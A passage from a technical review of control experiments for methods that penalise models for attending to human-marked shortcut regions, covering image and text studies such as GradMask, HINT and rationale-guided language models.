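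Training without the shortcut can rule out the possibility that the penalty simply reduces overfitting. GradMask passes this test on the enlarged hearts, where it raised AUC by 0.04 when the shortcut was reversed and by only 0.01 when there was no shortcut. But this doesn't show that the gain came from ignoring the marked regions, because HINT with random cues also helped only when the usual answers changed between training and test. A regulariser that stops a network from using a shortcut would give no gain on data without one.

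Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy as well, and argue that a properly grounded model would improve on both training and test data. That standard is too strict, because a model that gives up a shortcut must lose some training accuracy if the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the core feature does. The plant network of Schramowski and colleagues lost four points on the original images for this reason. A large fall in training accuracy is a reason to run the other controls, but it doesn't show that the marks failed.

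### Which studies ran them

Few studies have applied more than one or two of these controls. Selvaraju and colleagues, Wu and Mooney, and Simpson and colleagues did not test random marks. Viviano and colleagues trained without the shortcut but did not move the masks. Shrestha and colleagues tested inverted cues, random cues and a regulariser without cues. Ying and colleagues were the most thorough, testing random marks, a method without marks, and the effect of changing irrelevant objects.

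The evidence on penalties for a marked shortcut is spread across different experiments. Friedrich and colleagues ran the first control, using misplaced rectangles. Ross and colleagues ran the second by removing the flower measurements from the Iris-Cancer test data, and found that accuracy hardly changed. Both used planted shortcuts. In images of real skin lesions, covering the coloured patches still changed many predictions after training with masks, so the networks had not learned to ignore the patches.

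Ghitu and colleagues included a more recent version of the first control in their experiments with inaccurate masks. Masks far from the patches lowered R4's worst-group accuracy, as expected if the marks matter, but less than enlarged masks did. This smaller drop suggests that part of R4's gain comes from regularisation, although enlarged masks are themselves harmful because they suppress the core feature.

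Recent results on text give little reason to assume that human marks help by default. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) guided the attention of four language models towards words that people had highlighted, on 14 tasks each. Average performance over three runs improved on 6 tasks for two of the models, 7 for the third and 8 for the fourth. The total, 27 of 56 cases, is about as many as chance would produce. The guidance also didn't reliably make runs with different random seeds agree more often on the same texts. Because the comparison was with unguided models, the improvements can't be attributed to which words were highlighted.

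Ferreira and colleagues measured both how much text classifiers relied on the highlighted words and how accurate they were on texts from other sources. Greater reliance did not predict higher accuracy on those texts. When they forced the classifiers to rely more on the highlighted words, accuracy on those texts fell.
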